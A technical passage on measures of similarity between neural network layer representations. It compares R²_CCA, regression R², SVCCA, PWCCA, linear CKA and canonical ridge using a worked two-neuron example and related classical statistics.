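Changing the basis changes the individual R² values but not their average. In the example, the canonical variables have R² values of 1 and 0.36, which average 0.68. Rotating the basis by 45° gave M the rows (0.71, 0.42) and (0.71, −0.42). The squares in each row add up to 0.68, so both vectors in the rotated basis have an R² of 0.68.

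If X has only one neuron, R²_CCA is the ordinary R² of multiple regression, also called the squared multiple correlation. Cramer and Nicewander (1979), in *Some Symmetric, Invariant Measures of Multivariate Association*, showed that several measures of association between two sets of variables generalise this quantity, and that all of them are functions of the canonical correlations. Besides R²_CCA, one such function is 1 − Λ, where Wilks' lambda, Λ, is the product of all the terms 1 − ρᵢ² (SAS, *Introduction to Regression Procedures*). It also equals R² when X has one neuron, but with many neurons it reaches 1 as soon as a single canonical correlation does, as in the example, which makes it a poor measure of how much two layers have in common.

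### The plain average is not an R²

The sum of the unsquared correlations is the nuclear norm of M, so the mean canonical correlation is ‖M‖_*/p₁. R² is a share of variance, and variance is proportional to squared length, so a prediction with a correlation of 0.6 to its target explains 36% of the target's variance.

R²_CCA is at most the mean canonical correlation, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never increases it. It equals the square of that mean plus the variance of the correlations, so it is also at least the square. In the example, the correlations 1 and 0.6 have mean 0.8 and variance 0.04, so R²_CCA is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which is below 0.8.

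The plain average of the correlations and the average of their squares, R²_CCA, can still rank pairs of layers differently. Suppose one pair has correlations of 1 and 0, and another has 0.6 and 0.6. The plain average is higher for the second pair (0.6 versus 0.5), but R²_CCA is higher for the first (0.5 versus 0.36). Squaring gives relatively more weight to a few strong correlations than to many moderate ones.

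The plain average does have a geometric meaning of its own. Kornblith and colleagues discuss the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks for the rotation or reflection that brings one matrix as close as possible to another, and they show that the best achievable inner product is a nuclear norm. If we apply this to the orthonormal bases of two layers of equal width, the smallest possible squared distance between Q_Y and a rotated Q_X is

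2p₁ − 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_p₁)

The mean canonical correlation is therefore 1 − (this distance)/(2p₁). It measures how closely one basis can be rotated to match the other, whereas R²_CCA measures how well one can be predicted from the other.

The results differ because only the regression can shrink its predictions. For the second pair of canonical variables in the example, the regression predicts one variable as 0.6 times the other, which leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. A rotation has to use the other variable without shrinking it, so the squared distance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.8.

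### Raw activations as the target

The identity concerns a regression that few people would run unprompted, since its target is an orthonormal basis for X instead of the neurons themselves. Setting C = X gives the more natural score:

R²_LR = ‖Q_YᵀX‖² / ‖X‖²

In the example, the squared lengths of X's neurons are 100 and 4, so ‖X‖² = 104. Y predicts x₁ perfectly and explains 36% of x₂'s squared length, or 1.44 out of 4. R²_LR is therefore (100 + 1.44)/104 = 0.975, far above the R²_CCA of 0.68 for the same two layers.

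Both scores are averages of the same squared canonical correlations, with different weights. To see this, let H = Q_X U be the matrix whose columns h₁, h₂, … are the canonical variables of X. Because p₁ ≤ p₂, there are p₁ of them, and they form an orthonormal basis for X's column space. Projecting X onto its own column space changes nothing, so X = HHᵀX. The decomposition M = UΣVᵀ also gives

Q_YᵀH = Q_YᵀQ_X U = MᵀU = VΣ

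and combining the two,

Q_YᵀX = (Q_YᵀH)(HᵀX) = VΣHᵀX

V has orthonormal columns, so it does not affect the norm, and ‖Q_YᵀX‖² = ‖ΣHᵀX‖². Row i of HᵀX contains the inner products of hᵢ with every neuron in X, and Σ multiplies that row by ρᵢ. Write αᵢ for the sum of the squared inner products in row i:

αᵢ = (hᵢᵀx₁)² + (hᵢᵀx₂)² + …

The numerator of R²_LR is then Σαᵢρᵢ². The denominator is ‖X‖² = ‖HᵀX‖² = Σαᵢ, so

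R²_LR = Σαᵢρᵢ² / Σαᵢ

The weight αᵢ is proportional to the part of X's total variance that lies along hᵢ. In the example, the weights are 100 and 4, so the formula again gives (100 × 1 + 4 × 0.36)/104 = 0.975. Kornblith and colleagues derived this form to show how similar regression is to projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a variant that averages unsquared correlations with weights built from absolute inner products.

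R²_CCA is the equally weighted average of the squared canonical correlations ρᵢ². It equals R²_LR if X's neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variances, or if all the canonical correlations are the same. Otherwise, R²_LR can lie anywhere between the smallest and largest ρᵢ², depending on how much of X's variance each canonical variable explains.

The singular value decomposition of X gives a basis of X's principal components, ordered by how much of the layer's variance each one explains. If we predict each component from Y and compute its R², the plain average of these values is R²_CCA, and the average weighted by each component's variance is R²_LR. For example, suppose a layer has 100 dimensions, its first ten components hold 90% of the variance, and Y predicts those ten perfectly and the other ninety not at all. Then R²_LR is 0.9 and R²_CCA is 0.1.

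### Asymmetry and remixing

The canonical correlations are the same whichever layer is predicted, but the weights αᵢ come from the target alone, so R²_LR depends on which layer is the target. In the example, the direction that both layers share holds 96% of X's variance but less than 4% of Y's. Predicting Y from X therefore gives R²_LR = (4 × 1 + 100 × 0.36)/104 = 40/104 = 0.385, while predicting X from Y gives 0.975.

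The formula also settles which transformations matter. Any invertible linear transformation of the predictor Y leaves its column space alone, and hence Q_YQ_Yᵀ and every fitted value. Rotating the target X has no effect either, since ‖Q_YᵀXU‖ = ‖Q_YᵀX‖ and ‖XU‖ = ‖X‖ for any orthogonal U. Other remixings of X redistribute its variance among the canonical variables and so change the score. This table gives the scores for the example and for two altered versions of X:

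| Score | Original X | x₂ replaced by x₁ + x₂ | x₂ multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R²_CCA | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| R²_LR, predicting X from Y | 0.975 | 0.987 | 0.488 |
| R²_LR, predicting Y from X | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0.385 |

Replacing x₂ with x₁ + x₂ adds a second copy of the shared direction to X, so the weights become 200 and 4, and R²_LR rises to 201.44/204. Multiplying x₂ by ten instead raises the weight of the poorly matched direction from 4 to 400, and R²_LR falls to 244/500. These changes affect only the two predictions of X.

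A researcher who wants one number per pair of layers has to combine the two directions, which Kornblith and colleagues did by adding them. In the example, the average of 0.975 and 0.385 is 0.68, which equals R²_CCA only because the variances of the two layers happen to mirror each other. If x₂ is multiplied by ten, the average falls to 0.44 and no longer equals R²_CCA, so symmetrising R²_LR does not generally turn it into R²_CCA.

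### Layers of unequal width

The sum of squared canonical correlations is the same in both directions, because M and Mᵀ have the same norm. The R² can still differ, because it is this sum divided by the number of target dimensions. If we predict an orthonormal basis for the wider layer, Y, from the narrower layer, X, we divide by p₂. There are only p₁ canonical correlations, and none is above 1, so the R² is at most p₁/p₂.

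Suppose we add a copy of x₂ to Y in the example as a third neuron. Y's column space now contains all of X's, so both canonical correlations are 1. Predicting Q_X from Y gives an R² of 1, but predicting Q_Y from X gives 2/3, because a two-dimensional space cannot contain three perpendicular directions. If X has 100 neurons and Y has 400, predicting Q_Y from X gives at most 0.25, even if Y's column space contains all of X's. The convention p₁ ≤ p₂ avoids this limit by always making the narrower layer the target. A score of 1 then means that the wider layer's column space contains the narrower layer's, and up to 300 of the wider layer's dimensions have no effect on the score.

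Regression on raw activations has a looser limit. When Y is the target, any part of Y outside the span of its p₁ canonical variables is unexplained but still counts in the denominator, ‖Y‖². A p₁-dimensional predictor explains the most variance when it captures Y's p₁ leading principal components. If those components hold 99% of Y's variance, R²_LR can reach 0.99, however many neurons Y has.

Yanai's coefficient, mentioned earlier as the average of the squared canonical correlations, also depends on what their sum is divided by. Ramsay, ten Berge and Styan (1984), in *Matrix Correlation*, define it for matrices with the same number of columns, for which it equals R²_CCA. The R function *gcd.coef*, as described in R Documentation, allows unequal widths and divides the sum by √(p₁p₂). For a 100-neuron layer nested inside a 400-neuron layer, this gives 0.5, where R²_CCA gives 1. Linear CKA,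 a score that weights directions by their variance in both layers, gives the same value as this formula when applied to Q_X and Q_Y. Scores from software that uses this formula are comparable with R²_CCA only after multiplying by √(p₂/p₁).

### Overlap between two projections

The sum Σρᵢ² also has a reading that involves no choice of basis. Let P_X = Q_XQ_Xᵀ and P_Y = Q_YQ_Yᵀ be the matrices that project onto the two column spaces. The trace of a square matrix, written tr, is the sum of its diagonal entries, and moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change it. Hence

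tr(P_X P_Y) = tr(Q_XQ_XᵀQ_YQ_Yᵀ) = tr(Q_YᵀQ_XQ_XᵀQ_Y) = ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖² = Σρᵢ²

Yanai's coefficient is based on this trace. *Explicit Expressions of Projectors on Canonical Variables and Distances Between Centroids* (Yanai, 1981) expresses the sum of squared canonical correlations in the same way.

The trace of P_X is p₁, the number of dimensions in X's column space. The trace of the product counts the dimensions the two spaces share, with directions that nearly coincide counted as fractions of a dimension. It is 0 if the spaces are perpendicular and p₁ if X's space lies inside Y's. In the example, the two planes overlap by 1.36 dimensions out of 2.

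Dividing the sum of squared canonical correlations by p₁ gives an average, R²_CCA. If we pick a direction uniformly at random from X's column space and predict it from Y, the expected R² is R²_CCA.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, arrive at the same trace from a different question. They ask whether linear readouts trained on two layers would behave alike. Take a target z with one number per input, and fit it by least squares from X and again from Y. The two sets of fitted values are P_Xz and P_Yz, and their inner product measures how well the readouts agree. If the entries of z are random, uncorrelated and of unit variance, the expected inner product is

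E[zᵀP_X P_Y z] = tr(P_X P_Y) = Σρᵢ²

The expected squared lengths of the two fits are p₁ and p₂. For layers of equal width, dividing by √(p₁p₂) therefore gives R²_CCA.

This gives R²_CCA a functional meaning, but that meaning depends on the choice of targets. Because a random z has no structure, every direction in a layer is equally likely to matter for decoding it, whereas a real task, such as separating cats from dogs, makes some directions matter much more than others. Two layers could therefore agree closely on the readouts people would want to train and still have low average agreement on random ones.

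### Older names for the same quantities

Statisticians know Σρᵢ² as Pillai's trace, a standard statistic for testing whether several outcomes depend on a set of predictors. With X as the outcomes and Y as the predictors, let T = XᵀX hold the total sums of squares and products of the outcomes, and let H = XᵀP_YX hold the part that the regression explains. Pillai's trace is usually defined as tr(HT⁻¹), a matrix version of "explained divided by total". According to SAS's *The CANCORR Procedure*, the eigenvalues of T⁻¹H are the squared canonical correlations, so they sum to this trace. Brainder's *Another look into Pillai's trace* (2015) rewrites the definition as the trace of a product of two projections, as in the formula for overlap.

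In this notation, the difference between the two scores is a matter of when one divides:

R²_CCA = tr(HT⁻¹) / p₁ and R²_LR = tr(H) / tr(T)

R²_LR sums the explained and total variances over all neurons and then takes the ratio, so large variances dominate. R²_CCA divides the matrix H by the matrix T before summing, which removes the scale of every direction. In the example, T has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and H has 100 and 1.44. R²_LR is the ratio of the sums, 101.44/104 ≈ 0.975, and R²_CCA is the average of the ratios 1 and 0.36, which is 0.68.

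The SAS manual has an example of Pillai's trace in its original role, using three measurements on each of 13 skulls from three sites in Brazil and Bolivia. The trace for the effect of site is 0.447. Two indicator columns can encode three sites, so there are two squared canonical correlations, 0.262 and 0.185. Dividing the trace by 3 gives an R² of 0.149, out of a possible 2/3, for predicting the orthonormalised measurements from the site. Dividing it by 2 gives an R² of 0.224 for predicting the site indicators from the measurements. A trace this large would arise by chance about 54% of the time, so neither R² is evidence that the sites differ.

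R²_LR has an older name too. In 1968 Douglas Stewart and William Love proposed a "redundancy index" to measure how well one set of variables can predict another. Brainder's *Redundancy in canonical correlation analysis* (2019) sets out the calculation, which for a target X goes as follows:

1. Correlate every neuron in X with the canonical variable hᵢ, and average the squared correlations. The result is the share of X's variance that hᵢ captures, with every neuron counted equally.
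2. Multiply this share by ρᵢ².
3. Add up the products for all the canonical variables.

This index is the variance-weighted average derived above, computed on neurons rescaled to equal variance. *On the Optimality of the Simultaneous Redundancy Transformations* (Tyler, 1982) also defines it for variables in their original units, and credits a 1976 paper by Gleason with proving that it equals the share of the target's variance explained by linear regression. *The Effect of Affine Transformation on Redundancy Analysis* (Dawson-Saunders and Tatsuoka, 1983) extends the proof to targets with more variables than the predictor. It also shows that the index changes when the targets are transformed but not when the predictors are. Kornblith and colleagues' results on regression therefore have close counterparts in the psychometric literature of the 1970s and 1980s.

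Rescaling the neurons to equal variances first changes the index. In the example, the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated, so rescaling makes the weights equal, and the index is 0.68 in both directions instead of 0.975 and 0.385. But the index still changes if the neurons are remixed. If x₁ + x₂ replaces x₂, both neurons lie mostly along the shared direction, and the index for X rises to 0.988 even after rescaling. A reported R² is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers standardised the neurons.

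Cramer and Nicewander insisted on separating redundancy from association. According to Tyler, they considered it somewhat artificial to attach the redundancy index to CCA, which does not distinguish predictors from targets. The algebra is sound, but their objection matters in practice because computing R²_LR requires only an orthonormal basis for Y, not the canonical correlations. The canonical variables are also not the best directions for explaining R²_LR.

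When the regression in the example predicts Y from X, the canonical variable with a correlation of 1 contributes 4 of the 40 units of variance explained, and the one with a correlation of 0.6 contributes the other 36. Keeping only the top canonical variable would lose nine tenths of the explained variance. Redundancy analysis, which van den Wollenberg proposed in 1977, instead finds the weighted sums of the predictors that explain the most variance in the target. These sums are the principal components of the regression's fitted values, and Tyler proved that the first k of them together explain at least as much variance as any other k weighted sums of the predictors. According to SAS, CCA also amounts to a principal component analysis of the fitted values, but after a transformation that makes the residuals uncorrelated and equal in variance. That transformation exists only if every canonical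 correlation is below 1, because a perfectly predicted direction has no residual to rescale.

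## Variants that weight or discard directions

R²_CCA gives every direction in a layer's column space the same weight, however little of the layer's variance lies along it. In the running example, x₂ accounts for less than 4% of X's variance but determines half of the score. In the near-duplicate layer from the discussion of rounding error, the second direction carries only about 2.5 billionths of the variance, yet the small change to two of the layer's activations raises R²_CCA from 0.68 to 0.82.

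These variants either drop the low-variance directions before running CCA or keep every direction and give the low-variance ones less weight. Both use the variances that CCA removes when it orthonormalises the columns, so both lose some of CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations.

### SVCCA: dropping the small directions

Raghu and colleagues called their method singular vector CCA, or SVCCA. For centred matrices X and Y and a threshold t, usually 99%, it works as follows:

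1. Compute the singular value decomposition of each layer, X = U_XΣ_XV_Xᵀ and Y = U_YΣ_YV_Yᵀ.
2. In each layer, keep the smallest number of leading directions whose squared singular values add up to at least a share t of the total. Call these numbers k_X and k_Y.
3. Let Ũ_X and Ũ_Y contain the left singular vectors that remain. Their columns are already orthonormal, so no QR decomposition is necessary.
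4. Take the singular values of Ũ_XᵀŨ_Y, which are the canonical correlations of the truncated layers, and average them.

Raghu and colleagues' score is the average of the canonical correlations, ‖Ũ_XᵀŨ_Y‖_* / min(k_X, k_Y). Kornblith and colleagues also computed the average of the squared correlations, ‖Ũ_XᵀŨ_Y‖² / min(k_X, k_Y), which is R²_CCA for the truncated layers.

Suppose two layers have 200 dimensions each. They share 50 strong directions exactly, and the other 150 in each layer are faint and unrelated. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 and 150 of 0, which average 0.25. If the faint directions together hold less than 1% of the variance, SVCCA can remove them and return a score of 1. SVCCA also stabilises the score for the near-duplicate layer. At a 99% threshold, it keeps only one direction from that layer, and that direction's correlation with Y is almost exactly 1 both before and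 after the small change in activations.

Raghu and colleagues motivate truncation, the first step of SVCCA, with a slightly different case. Layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C have 200 each. Both B and C contain all of A's directions, but the other 150 are noise in B and useful in C. CCA gives 50 correlations of 1 for both pairs, A with B and A with C. Truncation can reveal the difference, because it reduces B to about 50 directions and leaves C with 200. The SVCCA score is still 1 for both pairs, however, because it divides the sum of the correlations by the smaller number of directions, which is 50 in both comparisons.

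Flattened convolutional layers have so many columns that the decompositions require a great deal of computation. Raghu and colleagues reduce the computation with a discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites each filter's grid of activations as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The transform is a rotation (in complex numbers), so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. They prove that activations at different frequencies are uncorrelated if the dataset contains every shifted copy of each image and the network treats opposite edges of an image as adjacent. The covariance matrix then splits into one small block per frequency. For the layer with 55 × 55 positions and 96 filters, this means 3,025 blocks of 96 × 96 instead of one matrix with 290,400 rows and columns. Ordinary image datasets do not contain all the shifted copies, but the covariance matrix that Raghu and colleagues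 plotted for one filter of a trained network was still approximately diagonal.

### Where to cut

X and Y each have singular values 10 and 2, so the first direction of each holds 100/104, or 96.2%, of its variance. At a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps both directions of each layer and equals the mean canonical correlation of 0.8. At 95%, it keeps only the first direction of each layer, which is the direction of x₁ for X and of y₂ for Y. These two neurons are uncorrelated, so the score is 0.

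The score jumps even though the layers are unchanged, because SVCCA gives each direction a weight of 1 or 0, and moving the threshold past 96.2% changes the weight of one direction in each layer. In a layer with hundreds of directions, a single change matters less, but the number of directions kept can still vary widely with the threshold. For example, if a layer has 100 directions whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a threshold of 95% keeps 11 of them, 99% keeps 38, and 99.99% keeps 99. All the directions kept count equally, so when the 38th is included, it has the same influence on the score as the first, despite having less than a thousandth of its variance.

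*When Neural Networks Using Different Sensors Create Similar Features* (2021) keeps enough components to explain 99.99% of the variance, to retain the low-variance components that a 99% threshold would remove. Raghu and colleagues regard most such directions as noise. A rare but important feature may also have little variance, so variance alone cannot show which view is right for a given layer.

The definition of the threshold also varies. The main text of Raghu and colleagues refers to 99% of the variance, but the formula in their appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. *The Curse of Low Task Diversity* (2022) does the same. Singular values fall more slowly than their squares, so this rule keeps more directions. Under this rule, a 99% threshold keeps 95 directions of the 100-direction layer instead of 38. In the example, the first singular value is 10/12, or 83%, of the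 sum, so a 95% threshold would keep both directions and give 0.8 instead of 0.

Other researchers fix the number of directions in advance. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, keep the top ten from each layer, average the squared correlations, and call the result CCA. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025), which compares vision and language models, describes a 99% cut-off but reports the score with ten correlations. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) replaces the average with a sum of Fisher z-transformed correlations, where z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). The transformation spreads out correlations near 1 and is infinite at ρ = 1, so the example would have no finite score at 99%. The sum also grows with the number of directions kept. Two published SVCCA values are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same cut-off and combined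 the correlations in the same way.

Truncation also weakens the invariance of CCA. Kornblith and colleagues point out that an invertible linear transformation leaves SVCCA unchanged only if each layer retains the same subspace afterwards. If we multiply x₂ by ten in the example, the variances of X's two directions become 100 and 400, and a 95% threshold now keeps both. Y still keeps only the direction of y₂, whose best match in X has a correlation of 0.6, so the score rises from 0 to 0.6. Raghu and colleagues noticed a mild form of this effect in trained networks. Batch normalisation layers, which rescale each filter's activations, fell slightly short of perfect similarity to the layers before them because rescaling had changed which directions made up the top 99% of the variance.

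### PWCCA: weighting by projections

A year after SVCCA, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, proposed keeping all the canonical correlations and averaging them with unequal weights. They had found that many canonical correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end were still changing after the network's performance had levelled off, which suggested that the corresponding directions were not needed for the task. Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, gives more weight to canonical variables that account for more of a layer's activations:

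1. Run CCA to get the correlations ρᵢ and the canonical variables hᵢ of X.
2. Orthonormalise the hᵢ again with Gram–Schmidt, since rounding errors may have left them slightly correlated.
3. For each hᵢ, add up the absolute values of its inner products with all the neurons of X: βᵢ = |hᵢᵀx₁| + |hᵢᵀx₂| + …
4. Compute the weighted average, PWCCA = Σβᵢρᵢ / Σβᵢ.

In the example, h₁ lies along x₁ and h₂ along x₂, so the weights are the lengths of the two neurons, 10 and 2. PWCCA is (10 × 1 + 2 × 0.6)/12 = 0.933, compared with a plain average of 0.8.

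Morcos and colleagues tested the weighting on artificial pairs of representations that shared some dimensions (signal) and differed in others (noise). As the ratio of signal to noise fell, the plain average increasingly underestimated the shared structure. PWCCA changed little, and SVCCA performed between the two. This setting is favourable to PWCCA because the researchers knew which dimensions were signal. PWCCA itself estimates importance from the size of the projections, as SVCCA does from variance.

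Kornblith and colleagues showed that squaring both the inner products and the correlations turns PWCCA into R²_LR. The weights βᵢ then become the αᵢ of the regression formula. In the example, the weights change from 10 and 2 to 100 and 4. This change alone would raise the score from 0.933 to 0.985, but squaring the correlations as well brings it to 0.975, which is R²_LR. The equivalence holds only if X, the layer the weights come from, is no wider than Y. If X is wider, its canonical variables don't span it. PWCCA leaves the rest of X out of the average, while R²_LR counts it as unexplained variance.

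PWCCA's weights sum the absolute values of inner products, not their squares. PWCCA therefore depends on how a layer distributes its variance among individual neurons, and rotating the neurons can change it. Suppose a canonical variable accounts for 100 units of a layer's variance. If all of it lies in one neuron, the inner product and the weight are both 10. If it is spread evenly over 100 neurons, each inner product is 1 and the weight is 100. The squared inner products add up to 100 in both cases. In the altered example, where x₁ + x₂ replaces x₂, the weights are 20 and 2, and PWCCA is 0.964. Rotating the two neurons by 45° changes the weights to 14.1 and 2.8 and lowers PWCCA to 0.933, while R²_LR stays at 0.987.

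PWCCA can also take different values for the same two layers when two canonical correlations are tied and a third differs from them. CCA may return any rotation of the tied canonical variables, and the rotation changes the sum of their absolute inner products with the neuron activations, which PWCCA uses as weights. R²_LR is unaffected because the rotation does not change the combined variance of the tied variables.

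PWCCA is also asymmetric, as Morcos and colleagues note, since the weights come from one layer. With weights from Y, the example gives (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.6)/12 = 0.667. With weights from X, Y's variances have no influence, so any invertible linear transformation of Y leaves the 0.933 unchanged. PWCCA can be high even when the two layers' dominant directions do not align. In the example, X's dominant direction aligns perfectly with Y's weakest one, and PWCCA is still 0.933. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is therefore too generous in describing PWCCA as counting two representations as similar when their dominant directions align.

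### Linear CKA: weighting by both layers' variances

Linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA, starts from inputs instead of neurons. For a centred layer X, the n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the inner product of the layer's responses to every pair of inputs. A large positive entry means that the layer responds to both inputs strongly and in similar ways. Linear CKA treats XXᵀ and YYᵀ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Kornblith and colleagues, who introduced it as a similarity score for neural networks, give the equivalent formula

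CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where all the norms are Frobenius norms. The numerator is the sum of the squared inner products between every neuron in X and every neuron in Y, because tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖². Statisticians have known the same quantity since the 1970s as the RV coefficient.

In the example, the numerator of linear CKA is 20² + 12² = 544, because the only non-zero inner products between the layers are 20, for x₁ and y₁, and 12, for x₂ and y₂. XᵀX has 100 and 4 on its diagonal and YᵀY has 4 and 100, so each norm in the denominator is √(100² + 4²) = √10016. Linear CKA is therefore 544/10016 ≈ 0.054.

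The responses to single inputs show why this is so low. Layer X responds to inputs 1 and 2 with (5, 1) and (5, −1), which point in nearly the same direction (cosine 0.92). Layer Y responds to them with (1, 7) and (1, −7), which point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.96). Someone who looked only at which inputs each layer groups together would conclude that the layers have little in common.

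### One formula with different weights

The singular value decomposition puts these scores side by side. Let u_X^i be the i-th left singular vector of X and λ_X^i the squared singular value, which is proportional to the variance along it, and likewise for Y. Let

s_ij = (u_X^i · u_Y^j)²

be the squared inner product of one direction from each layer. Kornblith and colleagues use the fact that left singular vectors are an orthonormal basis to write

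R²_CCA = Σᵢⱼ s_ij / p₁

and, since X = U_XΣ_XV_Xᵀ and Y has the same form,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λ_X^i λ_Y^j s_ij / (√Σᵢ(λ_X^i)² √Σⱼ(λ_Y^j)²)

Regression is halfway between them, with weights from the target only:

R²_LR = Σᵢⱼ λ_X^i s_ij / Σᵢ λ_X^i

The squared version of SVCCA also fits this pattern, with a weight of 1 for each direction kept and 0 for the others. PWCCA and the plain version of SVCCA do not fit it, because a sum of unsquared correlations is not a sum of the s_ij.

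In the example, X's strong direction (variance 100) has an s_ij of 0 with Y's strong direction and 1 with Y's weak one (variance 4). X's weak direction has an s_ij of 0.36 with Y's strong direction and 0 with Y's weak one, so all the overlap is between a strong direction and a weak one. R²_CCA gives both overlaps a weight of 1. R²_LR gives the perfect overlap a weight of 100 and the partial one a weight of 4. Linear CKA gives each overlap a weight of 100 × 4 = 400, but gives the pair of strong directions, which don't overlap, a weight of 10,000.

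The result depends on scale. For example, multiplying y₁ by 5 and dividing y₂ by 5 makes Y's strong direction the one it shares with X.

| Score | Original Y | Rescaled Y |
|---|---|---|
| R²_CCA | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| SVCCA (mean correlation), 99% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| SVCCA (mean correlation), 95% | 0 | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| PWCCA, weights from Y | 0.667 | 0.933 |
| R²_LR, predicting X from Y | 0.975 | 0.975 |
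| Linear CKA | 0.054 | 0.999 |

Without noise or rounding error, a linear readout could extract the same information equally well from either version of Y. The scores in the table that stay the same ignore Y's variances, except for SVCCA at 99%, which is unchanged only because it keeps both directions each time. Linear CKA and SVCCA at 95% depend almost entirely on whether the strongest directions coincide.

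Linear CKA treats the two layers symmetrically and requires no matrix decomposition. It also changes smoothly in cases where SVCCA changes abruptly. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) reports that CKA has largely replaced SVCCA for comparing networks trained from different starting weights, though researchers still compute SVCCA as a check.

A drawback of linear CKA is that it almost ignores small directions. When linear CKA compares a layer with itself, each direction contributes in proportion to the square of its variance, so in X the contributions are 10,000 and 16. Deleting x₂ from X removes 3.8% of the variance, yet the linear CKA between the full and the reduced layer is 0.999. Regression is more sensitive to the deletion, since predicting X from x₁ alone gives an R²_LR of 0.962.

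Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to make it more similar to a reference dataset. When they maximised linear CKA, the noise matched the reference's first principal component early on, but matched the second only when the score was already high. Linear regression behaved similarly. When they used a score based on the best rotation between the two datasets, the noise matched the second component much sooner. In real data, the components that a high score can miss may matter for the task, and *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA was slow to detect their removal from a language model.

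The participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², roughly indicates how many directions linear CKA takes into account. Harvey and colleagues describe it as a continuous version of a matrix's rank. It equals the number of directions if all have the same variance and approaches 1 if a single direction dominates. For both layers in the example, it is 104²/10016 ≈ 1.08. By this measure, each layer is close to one-dimensional, and the two layers' dominant directions are perpendicular.

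### Canonical ridge: moving between the scores

Hrishikesh Vinod introduced canonical ridge in 1976 to make CCA work when variables are nearly collinear. It searches for weights in the same way as CCA but adds a penalty to each length in the denominator:

max (Xw_X)ᵀ(Yw_Y) / (√(‖Xw_X‖² + κ_X‖w_X‖²) √(‖Yw_Y‖² + κ_Y‖w_Y‖²))

This amounts to adding κ_X to every diagonal entry of XᵀX and κ_Y to every diagonal entry of YᵀY. The penalty affects small directions most, because they require large weights. In the example, a weighted sum of length 1 needs a weight of 0.1 if it lies along x₁ and 0.5 if it lies along x₂. With κ_X = 4, the penalty adds 0.04 to the squared length of the sum along x₁ and 1 to the squared length of the sum along x₂.

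The solution again comes from singular value decompositions:

1. Decompose X and Y, and multiply each left singular vector by √(λ/(λ + κ)), using that layer's own κ. Call the resulting matrices Q̃_X and Q̃_Y. Kornblith and colleagues describe them as "partially orthogonalized" bases.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition Q̃_XᵀQ̃_Y = ŨΣ̃Ṽᵀ. The singular values are the maxima of the penalised search.
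3. If the canonical weights are of interest, recover them as W_X = V_X(Σ_X² + κ_XI)^(−1/2)Ũ, and likewise for Y.

Let f_i = λ_X^i/(λ_X^i + κ_X) and g_j = λ_Y^j/(λ_Y^j + κ_Y). The sum of the squared singular values is then Σᵢⱼ f_i g_j s_ij, so canonical ridge is another case of the same formula. Each factor is close to 1 for directions with much more variance than κ and close to 0 for those with much less. SVCCA also favors high-variance directions, but it gives each direction a weight of exactly 1 or 0.

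The penalised singular values are no longer correlations, and they shrink towards zero as the penalties grow. In the example, the sum of their squares is 1.36 without a penalty and 0.026 with κ_X = κ_Y = 100. To get a similarity score, one has to divide by the largest value the sum could take, or by an upper bound on it. Kornblith and colleagues consider several such bounds, and which score comes out depends on the choice:

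- Dividing by Σᵢ f_i g_i gives R²_CCA when both penalties are zero. If κ_Y stays at zero and κ_X grows, f_i approaches λ_X^i/κ_X. The factor 1/κ_X then cancels from the numerator and denominator, and the limit is R²_LR for predicting X from Y.
- Dividing by √Σᵢf_i² √Σⱼg_j² gives linear CKA in the limit where both penalties grow together. With no penalty, it gives R²_CCA if the layers have the same width.

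The table shows both paths for the example, using the first bound when only X has a penalty and the second bound when both layers have one.

| Penalty κ | On X only | On both layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.680 | 0.680 |
| 4 | 0.781 | 0.557 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.104 |
| 1,000 | 0.973 | 0.059 |
| Limit | 0.975 (R²_LR) | 0.054 (linear CKA) |

Harvey and colleagues relate CCA to linear CKA by extending their comparison of linear readouts. Each readout maximises its inner product with the target minus a penalty. If the penalty depends only on the size of the readout's output, the average agreement between the two layers' readouts gives R²_CCA for layers of equal width. A readout can then amplify a weak direction without a large penalty, as long as its output stays small. If the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, the same calculation gives linear CKA. A readout of x₂'s direction then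 needs weights five times as large as an equally strong readout of x₁'s, so the optimal readouts rely mostly on the strong directions. Canonical ridge penalises the size of both the output and the weights.

Harvey and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the covariance matrix C_X = XᵀX/n with (1 − α)C_X + αI, where the single parameter α is between 0 and 1. This is the same as a ridge penalty of κ = nα/(1 − α). In the example, with four inputs, α = 0.5 corresponds to κ = 4. The same α has a stronger effect on a layer with small activations than on one with large activations. Multiplying all of X's activations by ten while keeping κ_X fixed has the same effect on the normalised score as dividing κ_X by 100. The penalty must therefore be set relative to each layer's variance for the score to be invariant to uniform rescaling.

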